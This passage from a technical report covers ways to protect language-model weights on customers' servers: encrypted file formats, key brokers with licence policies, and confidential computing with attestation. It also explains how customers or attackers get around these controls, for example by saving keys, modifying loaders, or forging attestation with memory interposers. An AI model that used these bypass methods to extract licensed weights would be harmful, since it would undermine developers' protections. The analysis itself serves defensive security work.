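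In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2021) analysed 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app markets and found that 41% of those with on-device machine-learning models did not protect them at all. They used unsophisticated techniques to extract models from 66% of the apps that had some protection. This involved running the app and copying the decrypted model from memory, which does not require finding the key.

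If every copy of an app contains the same key, extracting it once exposes the model in every copy, and the developer can't change the key without updating them all. The study is five years old, and the models in those apps were far smaller than today's language models, but this weakness does not depend on a model's size.

### A key in a file or an environment variable

On a server, the customer can store the key separately from the software. CryptoTensors can read it from a key file or from the environment variable `CRYPTOTENSOR_KEYS`. In both places the key is in plain Base64, so anyone who can read it can use it. Environment variables also tend to get copied, because programs pass them to other programs they start and administrators often put them in deployment scripts. If a backup includes both the key and the weights, anyone who steals it can decrypt the weights.

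If the developer sends the key to the customer, the customer can use it without an internet connection and without depending on the developer's servers. However, the developer then has no control over the key and does not learn when or where the customer uses it.

### A key from a broker

With a broker, the customer's machine can store a login instead of the master key. The login might be an API key (a password for programs) or a private key with a matching certificate. When the server starts, the loader logs in and requests the master key, and the broker can refuse. The developer can cancel a stolen login but not a stolen master key. The broker also records which login requested a key and when.

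Zhu and colleagues designed CryptoTensors to work with such a service, but leave a demonstration of how the two interact to future work.

### An example licence

CryptoTensors' policies are written in Rego, a language from the open-source project Open Policy Agent. The loader's local policy and the broker's remote policy each calculate a value called `allow` from a set of facts called the input.

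The following remote policy licenses a model to one hospital, on one machine, until the end of June 2027:

```
package model
import rego.v1

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.customer == "st-anne-hospital"
    input.machine == "gpu-server-07"
    input.date <= "2027-06-30"
}
```

`allow` is false unless all three conditions in the braces hold. Comparing the dates as text works because the year comes first, then the month and the day. To approve another machine, the developer could add a second `allow` block, since Rego needs only one of the blocks to succeed.

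Suppose the hospital starts its server on 14 March 2027. The loader logs in and sends the broker the file's header and the machine's name. The broker checks the developer's signature on the header, then assembles the input from the customer's name in the login, the machine's name in the loader's message and the date on its own clock. All three conditions hold, so the broker returns the master key and the loader can decrypt the weights.

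The next day an employee copies the file to a laptop and tries to open it with the hospital's login. The loader reports the machine as "laptop-22", so the second condition fails and `allow` remains false. The broker sends no key, so the employee can't decrypt the file.

If an employee modifies the loader on another machine to report "gpu-server-07", the key broker receives the same input as it would from the real server and releases the key. The broker has applied the policy correctly, but it must rely on what the loader reports about the machine unless the hardware can prove it.

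### Checks on the customer's machine

The local policy is weaker still, because the customer controls the program that checks it. The developer's signature stops the customer from editing the policy's text, but CryptoTensors is open source, so a customer can delete the few lines that check the policy and rebuild the library.

The published library also cannot yet apply the example licence locally. CryptoTensors passes no input to the local policy, so `input.customer` has no value and the conditions fail. If a developer used the example as a local policy, the unmodified library would deny access to everyone, including the licensed hospital. Removing the line `default allow := false` would not help, because the result would then be undefined, which the library treats as an error. If a developer writes no policy, the library uses `allow = true`, which accepts everyone.

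A local expiry date might still work, because Rego can read the computer's clock without any input. But the customer can set the clock back.

### Expiry dates and machine limits

A broker can reliably enforce a licence condition only when it releases the key, and only if it can verify the relevant facts without relying on the customer's claims.

| Licence term | Broker's evidence | How a customer or thief can get around it |
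|---|---|---|
| Named customer | Login or certificate | Use a stolen login |
| Expiry date | The broker's own clock | Save the key before the licence expires |
| Approved machine | The loader's report | Modify the loader, or copy the decrypted weights to another machine |
| Number of uses | The broker's count of key releases | Save the key and reuse it |

A customer needs little skill to save the key, because the CryptoTensors library has a public function, `get_master_key`, that returns it to any Rust program that calls it. The file format is also public, so the customer can then decrypt the file with ordinary AES software at any time.

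Even an honest customer can run the model after the licence ends. If the hospital's server is running on 30 June, the weights are already in memory. The library does not contact the broker again, so the model keeps working until someone restarts the server. A developer who wants the model to stop on time has to add a regular licence check to the serving software, but the customer can remove this check too.

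### Revocation

To revoke a licence, the developer tells the broker to refuse further requests for the key. The customer can then no longer start the model unless they have already saved the key or the decrypted weights. Revocation also makes old encrypted copies useless to anyone who later finds them on a discarded disk.

Keeping the licence terms inside the file makes revocation harder. If the developer shortens the hospital's licence, the hospital can keep sending the old header, so the broker has to track which header is current. Extending a licence is also awkward, because the developer has to send the customer a new header.

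A broker that stores the terms in its own database avoids both problems, and any change applies from the next request.

### Replacing a master key

A developer who uses the library's `rewrap` function to replace a master key has to choose a new key for the same algorithm. It is safer to give the new key a new name, because CryptoTensors uses the first key it finds with the requested name, and it checks keys that a program has registered before it checks the environment variable. It can therefore use an old registered key instead of a new one with the same name, and the model will not load.

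When a developer replaces the master key, CryptoTensors leaves the data keys unchanged, so anyone who saved them while they had access can still decrypt the weights. Qwen3-8B has 399 data keys of 32 bytes each, or 12,768 bytes in total. To prevent someone with the saved keys from decrypting the next release, the developer has to encrypt it with new data keys, though that person can still decrypt the old release.

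The same problem affects developers who use `rewrap` to prepare copies for several customers. Each customer has a different master key, so a leaked master key identifies the customer it came from. But all the copies share the same data keys, so a customer can publish those 12,768 bytes anonymously and unlock the model for everyone. The developer can avoid this by encrypting the weights separately for each customer, which means storing another 16 GB file each time.

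### Offline use and broker outages

Some customers cannot contact an outside broker, such as a hospital that keeps its patient records on a network with no internet connection. The developer can give such a customer a key file, but then has no way to enforce an expiry date. Installing a broker inside the hospital's network doesn't solve the problem on ordinary hardware, because the hospital would control both the broker and the loader.

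If the broker fails, servers that have already loaded the model keep running, but new or restarted ones cannot load it. The library requests the master key separately for each file it opens. Qwen3-8B has five files, so an outage during start-up could leave the server able to open only some of them.

A plug-in could reduce the risk by storing the key for a limited time. Suppose it keeps a key for at most T hours and renews it every r hours. The worst time for an outage to begin is just before a renewal, when the stored key is already r hours old. The customer can therefore always start the model during an outage shorter than

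T − r.

Revocation takes longest to have an effect when the developer revokes a licence just after a renewal, because the customer can still start the model for another T hours. With T = 72 and r = 24, the customer can keep working through any outage shorter than 48 hours, but revocation can take 72 hours. A customer who needs to work offline for a month needs a T of at least a month, so revocation could take that long too. These limits assume that the plug-in deletes the key on time.

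If a developer goes out of business, its customers permanently lose the model at their next restart unless they broke the rules and secretly saved the key. Customers who depend on the model can ask for a contract under which a third party holds a copy of the key and releases it if the developer closes.

### Intel's OpenVINO Security Add-on

Intel built the Security Add-on, a complete licensing system, for OpenVINO, its toolkit for running neural networks. OpenVINO itself does not encrypt models. The add-on divides the work among three roles: a model developer who encrypts the model and writes the licences, a software vendor who runs the licence service, and a user who runs the model. In the documented release, one person acts as both developer and vendor.

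The instructions from OpenVINO use a small face-detection model as an example. To issue a 30-day licence, the developer goes through these steps:

1. Encrypt the model's two files into one archive and generate a master licence.
2. Create a signed record of the approved software environment.
3. Obtain the user's certificate.
4. Combine the master licence, the software record, the certificate and the 30-day limit into a licence for that user.
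5. Register the licence with the licence service, and send the user the archive and the licence.

When the user's server tries to load the model, the Add-on contacts the licence service over the internet. If the licence is valid, the server loads the model and starts answering requests. The licence identifies the service's certificate, which makes it harder for a user to set up a fake service that approves everything. According to OpenVINO, a developer can also limit how many times a user runs the model.

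These licences contain the same three kinds of condition as the hospital example, but the evidence about the machine is better. The Add-on requires a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that can store keys and record which software a computer has started. However, the model runs in a virtual machine on the user's own computer, and a TPM does not encrypt the virtual machine's memory, so a user who administers the computer can still read the decrypted weights.

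Intel has stopped developing the Add-on. According to the project's notice, as reproduced in an index of open-source software, Intel will provide no more bug fixes or releases. The repository is archived and was last changed on 28 October 2024. It had only 16 stars on GitHub, which suggests that few developers used it. Because software vendors run their own licence services, Intel's withdrawal does not by itself cut off existing users. The code is also open source, so someone else could maintain it, but anyone who relies on it now has to find and fix its security flaws without Intel.

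### KoalaVault

KoalaVault offers a key service for CryptoTensors files and makes the only plug-in that the library accepts. The customer supplies an API key, the names of the model and its owner, and the model's folder. The plug-in logs in to KoalaVault's servers, checks the integrity of the serving framework and retrieves the keys. KoalaVault also provides a ready-made container that runs vLLM with the plug-in.

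KoalaVault distributes the plug-in only in compiled form, under a proprietary licence. A public build record links each download to a commit in KoalaVault's private code repository, so customers can check where the plug-in came from but can't read its source code. A hospital would have to run the plug-in, which communicates with an outside server, on the machine that handles its patients' data.

The integrity check is supposed to stop a customer from using a modified framework to steal the key. KoalaVault does not explain in the package's description how the check works. The plug-in runs on Linux, macOS and Windows and lists only Python and the CryptoTensors library as requirements, so the check apparently does not need trusted hardware. Without trusted hardware, a customer who controls the operating system could alter the plug-in or give it false information.

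KoalaVault also states that keys never pass through the Python interpreter. This makes accidental exposure, such as in a Python error log, less likely. But the plug-in uses the standard CryptoTensors interface, which requires it to pass the master key to the library. A customer could modify the library to save the key at that point, and only the integrity check guards against this. Keeping the plug-in's code secret makes an attack more laborious but, on an ordinary computer, not impossible.

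The customer also has to keep the API key safe. KoalaVault's example command for starting the container includes the API key both as an environment variable and as an option. Someone who copies that command from a script and can get the encrypted file may be able to request the master key, unless KoalaVault's servers make further checks.

### Compared with a contract or a gated download

In a gated download, such as Meta's original release of LLaMA, the developer approves each recipient before the download, but every copy then works for anyone, indefinitely. With a broker, a copy is useless without a key, and the developer can decide whether to release the key each time the customer starts the model. This helps most with customers who intend to follow the rules but lose track of old files, because nobody has to search their backups for copies when the licence ends.

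A customer who plans to cheat needs the broker's approval only once. After saving the key, they are in the same position as someone who has downloaded an unencrypted model, and the developer has to rely on the contract. The broker's records might help in court as evidence that the customer received the key, but they are not evidence of what the customer did with it.

A contract can also cover behaviour that a broker never detects, such as training a rival model on the licensed model's answers. A contract needs no server and works offline, whereas the OpenVINO Add-on required each participant to prepare a physical computer and a virtual machine, and the vendor needed access to a certificate authority for real deployments.

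A contract and a separate key file for each customer are probably enough for a developer with a few trusted customers. The key files protect the model if someone steals the encrypted file, and they keep working if the developer's servers fail. A broker becomes more useful when there are many customers, or when licences expire too often for the developer to follow up on each one.

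## Releasing keys only to verified hardware

A trusted execution environment gives a key broker better evidence than the loader's own report, because the hardware signs a statement of which software is running. The environment also hides that software's memory from the machine's operator. The broker can therefore release a master key to a customer's server without revealing it to the customer.

### Shielding memory from the operator

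A trusted execution environment prevents the server's operating system and hypervisor from reading the memory it protects. The type that suits language models protects an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. AMD's server processors provide this through SEV-SNP, and Intel's through TDX. The processor creates a secret key for each protected virtual machine and never reveals it to any software. It uses the key to encrypt data that the virtual machine writes to the memory chips and to decrypt the data when the virtual machine reads it back. A hypervisor that reads the same addresses gets ciphertext or an error.

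The operator still controls the disk, the network and when the virtual machine starts and stops, but can no longer copy the weights out of memory.

Protecting only the CPU would leave the weights readable on the GPU. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs therefore have a confidential mode that, according to NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?*, makes the GPU part of the trusted execution environment. The whole model then runs in protected memory, which rules out the attacks on designs that hide only some layers.

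Data also has to travel safely between the two chips. In one mode for the Blackwell B200, a data-centre GPU, it passes through a staging area that NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* call a bounce buffer. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights from the file and re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the GPU, which then decrypts them. The operator can read the buffer, but it holds only encrypted data.

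The combination restricts how customers can use their servers. For the version that runs under Kubernetes, a program that manages software across many servers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. A hospital with eight GPUs in one server could not reserve four for the protected model and use the others for its own work.

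Outsiders also cannot check most of the GPU's protection, so a developer who relies on it has to trust NVIDIA's engineering. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's design, notes that NVIDIA has published the source code of some components but builds most into the chip or distributes them only in compiled form.

### What attestation proves

Even with protected memory, the hospital could start a confidential virtual machine with a modified serving framework that saves the decrypted weights to disk. The *Confidential Inference Paper* uses the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition of confidential computing, which for this reason requires the environment to be attested as well as hardware-based.

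Attestation starts with a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software. In simplified form, the hardware goes through the components c₁, c₂ and so on (the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the disk image) and updates a running value m with a hash function H:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

The symbol ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. Changing one byte of any component changes the final value, and nobody knows a practical way to build different software with the same fingerprint. The processor signs the final value, along with its own firmware version and security settings, using a private key that is supposed to never leave the chip. A chain of certificates links that key to AMD or Intel. The GPU produces its own signed report, with a certificate chain that leads to NVIDIA.

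A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip is running particular software with the chip's protections switched on, but not that the software is safe. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out that if an approved program has a function for exporting weights, attestation does not remove it. The attestation report also doesn't identify the customer, so the broker still needs a login or certificate for that.

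The developer has to know the right measurement in advance, and usually gets it by building the virtual machine's disk image and computing its fingerprint. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the developer or operator to register the image's fingerprint before the broker releases any production key. Every update, even a small security patch, changes the fingerprint. If the hospital installs a patched image before someone registers the new fingerprint, the model will not start.

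### A key release step by step

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key release for confidential containers, in which Kubernetes runs each group of containers inside its own small confidential virtual machine. Suppose that the hospital starts such a machine to run a private fine-tune of Qwen3-8B:

1. A helper program in the virtual machine, the attestation agent, contacts the key broker, which runs elsewhere.
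2. The agent collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to the broker.
3. The broker forwards the evidence to a separate attestation service.
4. The attestation service compares the measurements with the expected ones and applies the security policy. It can pass some of the evidence to a service run by the chip's manufacturer, such as NVIDIA's for GPUs.
5. If everything matches, the broker sends the agent a token that records the result.
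6. The agent uses the token to request the master key. The broker retrieves the key from its key store and sends it to another helper program inside the virtual machine.
7. That program hands the key to the container with the model, which decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The operator can't obtain the key or the weights even by watching all the network traffic. If the evidence doesn't match, the virtual machine gets no key and holds only ciphertext.

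The fourth step makes the developer dependent on the chip makers' online services as well as on their chips. Intel runs an attestation service that can check NVIDIA GPUs with its own local verifier, but according to Intel's *GPU Attestation*, this verifier still gets its reference measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA. A hospital network with no internet connection would need a local copy of that data, which could miss a certificate that NVIDIA has since revoked.

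### Fresh challenges and sealed keys

An administrator at the hospital could record the evidence from a genuine start-up, launch a modified virtual machine the next day and send the broker the recording. To prevent this, the verifier in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* first issues a nonce, a random number used only once. The processor includes the nonce in the data it signs, so an old recording fails the check because its nonce doesn't match the new one.

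A fresh nonce does not stop an attacker who relays messages. The attacker requests a key from the broker, receives a nonce and passes it to a genuine virtual machine, which returns valid, fresh evidence. The attacker then forwards that evidence to the broker. If the broker sent the key to whoever requested it, the attacker would receive the key.

The solution is to seal the key to the virtual machine that produced the evidence. When the machine starts, it generates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. With n for the nonce and p for the temporary public key, it asks the processor to include the following value in the signed evidence:

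r = H(n ‖ p)

The broker recomputes r from n and p, checks that it matches the value in the evidence, and encrypts the master key with p. The attacker can still forward the messages but cannot decrypt the reply. Substituting another public key would change r, so it would no longer match the evidence.

The nonce is still necessary with sealing. A bug in the serving software might let an attacker copy a virtual machine's temporary private key. Without a fresh nonce, the attacker could then replay that machine's old evidence and decrypt every reply for as long as the broker accepted the old measurement.

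### NVIDIA's designs for customers' machines

NVIDIA has turned this process into two reference architectures (detailed plans that other companies can follow) for running private models on customers' own servers. One uses Kubernetes and the other ordinary virtual machines. It last updated the virtual-machine version on 1 June 2026.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to that version compares three ways of supplying a model. Access over the internet protects the developer's weights, and a readable copy on the customer's server protects the customer's data. NVIDIA presents the third, an architecture that depends on NVIDIA GPUs, as protecting both.

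The developer builds and signs the virtual machine image and encrypts the model. The hospital, or a company working for it, starts the image on approved hardware. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* allows vLLM and other serving frameworks inside the image, but requires every component that can access unencrypted weights, prompts, answers or intermediate results to be inside it too.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns responsibilities to seven parties. Four of them matter most for protecting the weights:

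| Party | Controls | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The image, the encrypted weights and the conditions for key release | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Data owner | Permitted users and the handling of inputs, outputs and logs | Readable weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | The server, its network and the launch of the virtual machine | Readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
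| Key-release authority | The expected measurements, the policy and the key store | Control of the server or virtual machine, by default |

A hospital that runs the model in its own data centre is both data owner and platform operator. Combining these roles is safe for the developer, because neither gives access to the weights. But the hospital should not also be the key-release authority. If its staff could edit the list of expected measurements, they could add the measurement of a modified image, and the broker would release the key to that image.

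This risk matters because NVIDIA's workflow stores the keys in a key-management system on the customer's premises. The model can then restart if the link to the developer fails, but the developer or a third party must control the system's settings. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the architecture does not cover.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* describes how to check an installation using a test key that protects nothing. An approved virtual machine should receive the key, but one with an altered disk image, kernel, firmware or launch policy, or with a GPU outside the required confidential mode, should not. The operator keeps the logs of each refusal as evidence that the checks work.

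Even changing the number of virtual processors should cause a refusal. This inconveniences administrators who only want to give a busy model more computing power, because the key-release authority must first approve the new configuration. In regular use, the verifier also rejects outdated evidence and revoked certificates.

The architecture also doesn't stop the operator from switching the server off or blocking its network, and a bug in the serving software could still expose the weights. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against physical attacks or side channels (clues, such as timing, that a computer gives off while it works).

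The architecture also does not protect the hospital against a malicious image from the model provider, although patients' records pass through that image. The hospital's main defence is to block any network connection it has not approved. NVIDIA suggests that the two sides agree on network paths and logging rules without inspecting each other's source code, but says that sensitive deployments may still need a source review or an outside audit.

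The security company Fortanix has implemented the virtual-machine version. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, this implementation has been validated on Dell servers with AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that Fortanix also works with Deepgram, a speech-recognition company, to protect model weights and audio on customers' premises. Dell and SpaceXAI use NVIDIA's technology for a similar purpose.

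### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA introduced a third option, Confidential Bare Metal, which gives a tenant an entire physical server instead of a virtual machine. According to NVIDIA, AI labs and other model owners have full control of the servers and operate and verify the environment themselves, while the company that provides the servers remains outside the trusted boundary.

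The main difference with Confidential Bare Metal is that the developer manages the software stack. In the other two options, the platform operator runs the host system and the developer's image runs in a protected area on top of it. Confidential Bare Metal suits a lab that rents whole servers from several cloud companies and wants the same system on all of them.

This approach is a worse fit for a hospital that wants to run the model itself. The hospital would have to give the developer control of a server, and the developer's software would then process patients' records with even less involvement from the hospital's administrators.

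The launch also extended NVIDIA's confidential computing to larger systems, including the Grace Blackwell NVL72, which links 72 GPUs. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Google Cloud is adding support on its machines that use a newer version of that system. The cloud companies CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential computing, though the report does not specify which of them offer the bare-metal option.

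### Hiding the customer's data from the provider

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault, its service for hosting those models. Customers of a hosted service never receive the weights, even encrypted, so the developer has less reason to worry that customers will copy them. An encrypted hosted service mainly addresses customers' concern that the provider could read their data.

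Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests from Apple devices on remote servers, has the same aim. Apple is expanding it with NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, and NVIDIA promises that not even the people who built the system can look at users' data.

These services can use the same hardware as an encrypted model on a customer's server, but the customer's software checks the server's evidence before sending data. When a developer distributes an encrypted model, the developer's broker checks the evidence before sending the key. A hospital that has to keep patient records on its own network can't send them to a hosted service, however secure, so it needs the model on its own machines.

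### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI software in trusted hardware, proposed an open standard for the conditions under which a customer's server can unlock a model. It uses a signed file, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), that identifies a model's weights and lists the software and hardware allowed to decrypt them. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that confidential AI had so far protected the customer from the model, while "WCM protects the model from the customer." The standard is still a developer preview.

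The manifest needs signatures from both the builder, which made the model, and the custodian, which runs the key-release service. An outsider who steals only one party's signing key therefore cannot produce a valid manifest. This does not protect the builder from a dishonest custodian, who has access to the model's key and could release it without following the manifest. The builder still has to choose a custodian it trusts or run the service itself.

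The broker also stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance, so customers can't get more generous terms by sending an old CryptoTensors header. Siddique's article for the Agentic AI Foundation explains that valid signatures alone do not give a requester's policy authority.

The manifest lists accepted measurements. A protected program that requests the key must supply matching evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the policy requires it. WCM also requires a single-use challenge, and the broker seals the key to the program that supplied the evidence.

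WCM also limits how long a key remains usable. The protected program must renew its authorization at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop answering requests and erase the key. This rule is easy to remove from ordinary software, but in a trusted execution environment, removing it changes the program's measurement, so the altered program would not receive the key at its next start.

Renewal allows the developer to end a licence while the model is running, which CryptoTensors cannot do. It also makes a broker failure more damaging, because even a server that has already loaded the model must stop if the outage lasts past the renewal deadline. The program also needs a clock that the operator cannot turn back. Siddique adds that changing a status flag in Python doesn't prove that the program has erased the key from memory.

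Derived models are harder to cover because fine-tuning or quantizing a protected model changes its weights, so a manifest that identifies only the original does not apply to the result. WCM includes lineage records that can show which model an authorised derivative came from, but someone who has extracted readable weights can leave a copy undeclared. Keeping the original weights inside approved software that has no way to export them is a stronger protection. The customer could then fine-tune the model only with a program that the builder had approved.

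### Tests and hardware runs

OPAQUE published 91 conformance checks, which test whether software follows the standard. The checks have four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks, and cover the manifest's signatures, key release, custody while the program runs, and the lineage of derived models. The reference software passes all 91, but Siddique describes this as a self-test, not independent certification.

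The public demonstration requests a key twice. In Siddique's run, the program with the approved measurement received a key and the one with a changed measurement did not. This shows that the comparison works, but the evidence is synthetic, the key is a placeholder, and the broker and the supposedly protected program run in the same ordinary Python process. The demonstration uses no trusted hardware, so it does not test whether an operator could read the program's memory.

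The 91 checks are similarly limited because they use made-up certificates for the processor and don't cryptographically verify GPU evidence. The missing GPU verification is a serious gap for language models, because the weights are on the GPU most of the time.

OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It reports that two independent builds of its software kit were identical across 5,948 files. Matching builds help others confirm that the compiled software comes from the published source code, but they don't show that the source code is secure. The hardware runs are better evidence than the demonstration, though the company that designed the standard ran them itself. Siddique acknowledges that an open format needs independent implementations, and none has been announced.

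### Using a manifest with an encrypted file

The encrypted weight format protects the file, and the manifest specifies which software on which hardware may receive the master key.

To combine them, a developer could encrypt the Qwen3-8B fine-tune with CryptoTensors and give the master key to a WCM broker. The developer would then build an image containing vLLM and the CryptoTensors library, and list the image's measurement in the manifest. When the hospital started the image, the broker would check the evidence and send the master key, and the library would decrypt the weights in protected memory.

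This arrangement would fix several weaknesses that CryptoTensors has on an ordinary server. The hospital could not delete the local policy check, edit the library to save the weights or write a program that calls `get_master_key`, because each change would alter the measurement. The developer could also add a check that rejects files without encryption fields, and the hospital could not remove it.

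Nobody appears to have published such a combination, and Pogorelec's account of the WCM launch mentions no encrypted file format. CryptoTensors accepts only KoalaVault's plug-in, so the developer would have to write a new key provider in Rust and compile it into the image. That is a modest obstacle because the developer builds the image anyway.

The two sets of conditions could also conflict. A CryptoTensors file has its own remote policy, but the library never sends that policy to a key provider, so the manifest would have to take precedence. NVIDIA's Kubernetes profile is another option, because its key-release policy uses Rego, as CryptoTensors does. A developer could reuse some licence rules there, but would have to replace the machine name reported by the loader with measurements signed by the hardware.

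The developer would also have to decide what the manifest covers. If it contained a hash of the complete file, every use of `rewrap` would require a new manifest, because `rewrap` changes the header. If it covered only the encrypted tensors, one manifest could serve many customers, but checking it would not reveal that someone had restored an old header.

Instead of encrypting tensors, a developer using a confidential virtual machine could put ordinary Safetensors files on an encrypted volume and have the broker release the volume's key. This would require no changes to the serving framework. CryptoTensors is more useful if the developer wants to distribute the model through a public hub as individual files, or if only some customers have trusted hardware.

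## What can still leak after the key is released

Once a machine uses the master key to decrypt the weights, the file's encryption no longer protects them. Even with trusted hardware, approved software may leak the weights, an attacker may forge the hardware's evidence that it is running approved software, and the chips may reveal information through their timing or power use.

### Weights in ordinary memory

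On an ordinary server, CryptoTensors keeps decrypted tensors in readable memory. According to Zhu and colleagues, the library makes another copy when it passes a tensor from its Rust code to Python. The serving framework then copies the weights to the accelerator, so an administrator may find them in several places. An administrator can save a running program's memory to disk with routine debugging tools.

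Decrypted weights can also leak by accident. An operating system that runs short of memory may move some data from memory to a swap file on the disk, and a crash report may include a copy of a program's memory. Either could leave readable weights on a disk that was supposed to hold only ciphertext.

The threat model for CryptoTensors leaves out the memory of a running server, which a file format cannot protect anyway.

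An attacker on a shared GPU does not need to be an administrator. *GPUBreach* (2026) gains read access to another user's GPU memory with Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. The researchers copied the weights of running language models and computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the share of zeros. These statistics were enough to match fine-tuned models to their base families, with similarity scores above 0.99 out of 1. They left rebuilding a working model from the copied memory to future work.

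### Approved software that leaks

A customer who wants to copy the weights out of a confidential virtual machine has to go through the approved software, which may have flaws that attestation does not reveal. Suppose the developer's image contains vLLM and the CryptoTensors library. The library's save function writes an ordinary, unencrypted Safetensors file unless the caller supplies an encryption configuration. The server never saves weights this way in normal operation, but a customer who exploited a flaw to run Python code inside the virtual machine could use the function to export readable weights. The launch measurement would not reveal the intrusion, because it records only the software as it was at launch. The developer can remove the save function from the image, but an attacker who can run code could write a replacement.

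The customer has many chances to look for such a flaw, because the server has to accept the customer's prompts. Blocking outgoing connections at the hospital's firewall protects patient data from a dishonest developer, but it does not protect the weights from the hospital, which controls the firewall. Any limit on what leaves the virtual machine therefore has to be part of the measured image.

Restricting the machine to text output does little to protect the keys. At 1,000 tokens a second and about four bytes per token, smuggling out the 16 GB of Qwen3-8B would take 46 days. But the customer already has the encrypted file and needs only the 32-byte master key, which fits in a single answer, or the 399 data keys, which would take about three seconds to send. The image should therefore erase all the keys as soon as it has loaded the model. This includes closing the CryptoTensors file, because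 the library keeps a copy of the master key until then.

Logs and crash reports can also leak data. NVIDIA says its virtual-machine design does not protect against applications that log their own inputs and outputs. Such logs mainly expose the customer's data, but a crash report that includes memory could expose the weights or keys.

The protection layer has bugs too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in the software that manages Intel's protected virtual machines. The most serious one let a hypervisor fully compromise a protected machine, because the machine could become open to debugging while it moved between servers. The other four could leak the management software's confidential memory.

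Intel supplied fixes before the planned disclosure on 10 February 2026 and arranged for attestation to show whether a machine has them. The key broker should require them, because an operator who wants the weights has a reason not to install them.

### Physical attacks on memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. All three require someone to open the server.

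| Attack | Hardware attacked | Reported cost | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for forging SGX attestation |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program on an AMD machine |

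SGX is an Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap attack obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes and was demonstrated against four blockchain networks.

Battering RAM uses an interposer to redirect protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The interposer behaves normally until a switch is flipped, and then it can corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, says that limited access to the motherboard is enough to carry it out. Battering RAM worked despite the software fixes Intel and AMD had already issued for BadRAM, an earlier attack from the same team.

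WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory traffic. They exploit the fact that the processors encrypt memory deterministically. With K for the encryption key, a for the memory address and P for the plaintext, the ciphertext is

C = E(K, a, P).

Writing the same value to the same memory address under the same key produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees enough writes can build a dictionary that links ciphertexts to values. In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2026) acknowledges that this memory encryption keeps data confidential only from a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext once, not from one who watches it as the data changes.

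This method works better against cryptographic keys than against the weights. A program performs many small calculations with a key, and these leave recognisable patterns in memory, whereas the weights are large and rarely change once loaded. But an attacker who obtains the right key can use it to decrypt the weights.

### Forging a trusted machine

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant of the three attacks to language models because it defeats TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. The researchers built their interposer with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker also has to modify the server's operating system, which the server's owner can do.

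The researchers extracted an Intel-certified attestation key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which means that Intel's checks had found nothing wrong with it. With this key, they could sign evidence for any software running on any computer, even one with no protection.

Nonces and sealing both rely on the hardware's signing key being secret. An attacker who has the signing key can forge evidence that includes the approved measurement, the key broker's fresh nonce and a temporary public key of their own. This evidence would pass the key broker's checks, so the broker would seal the master key to the attacker's public key, and the attacker could decrypt it.

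GPU attestation did not prevent the attack. Chuang and colleagues presented genuine evidence from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. In tests on two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, they passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing check while running the work without any protection. The forged processor evidence made the GPU appear to belong to a trusted machine, so they did not need to break the GPU's own protections.

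On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine. These processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory bus. If the same technique worked on the temporary private key that decrypts a broker's reply, the attacker could recover the master key without forging anything.

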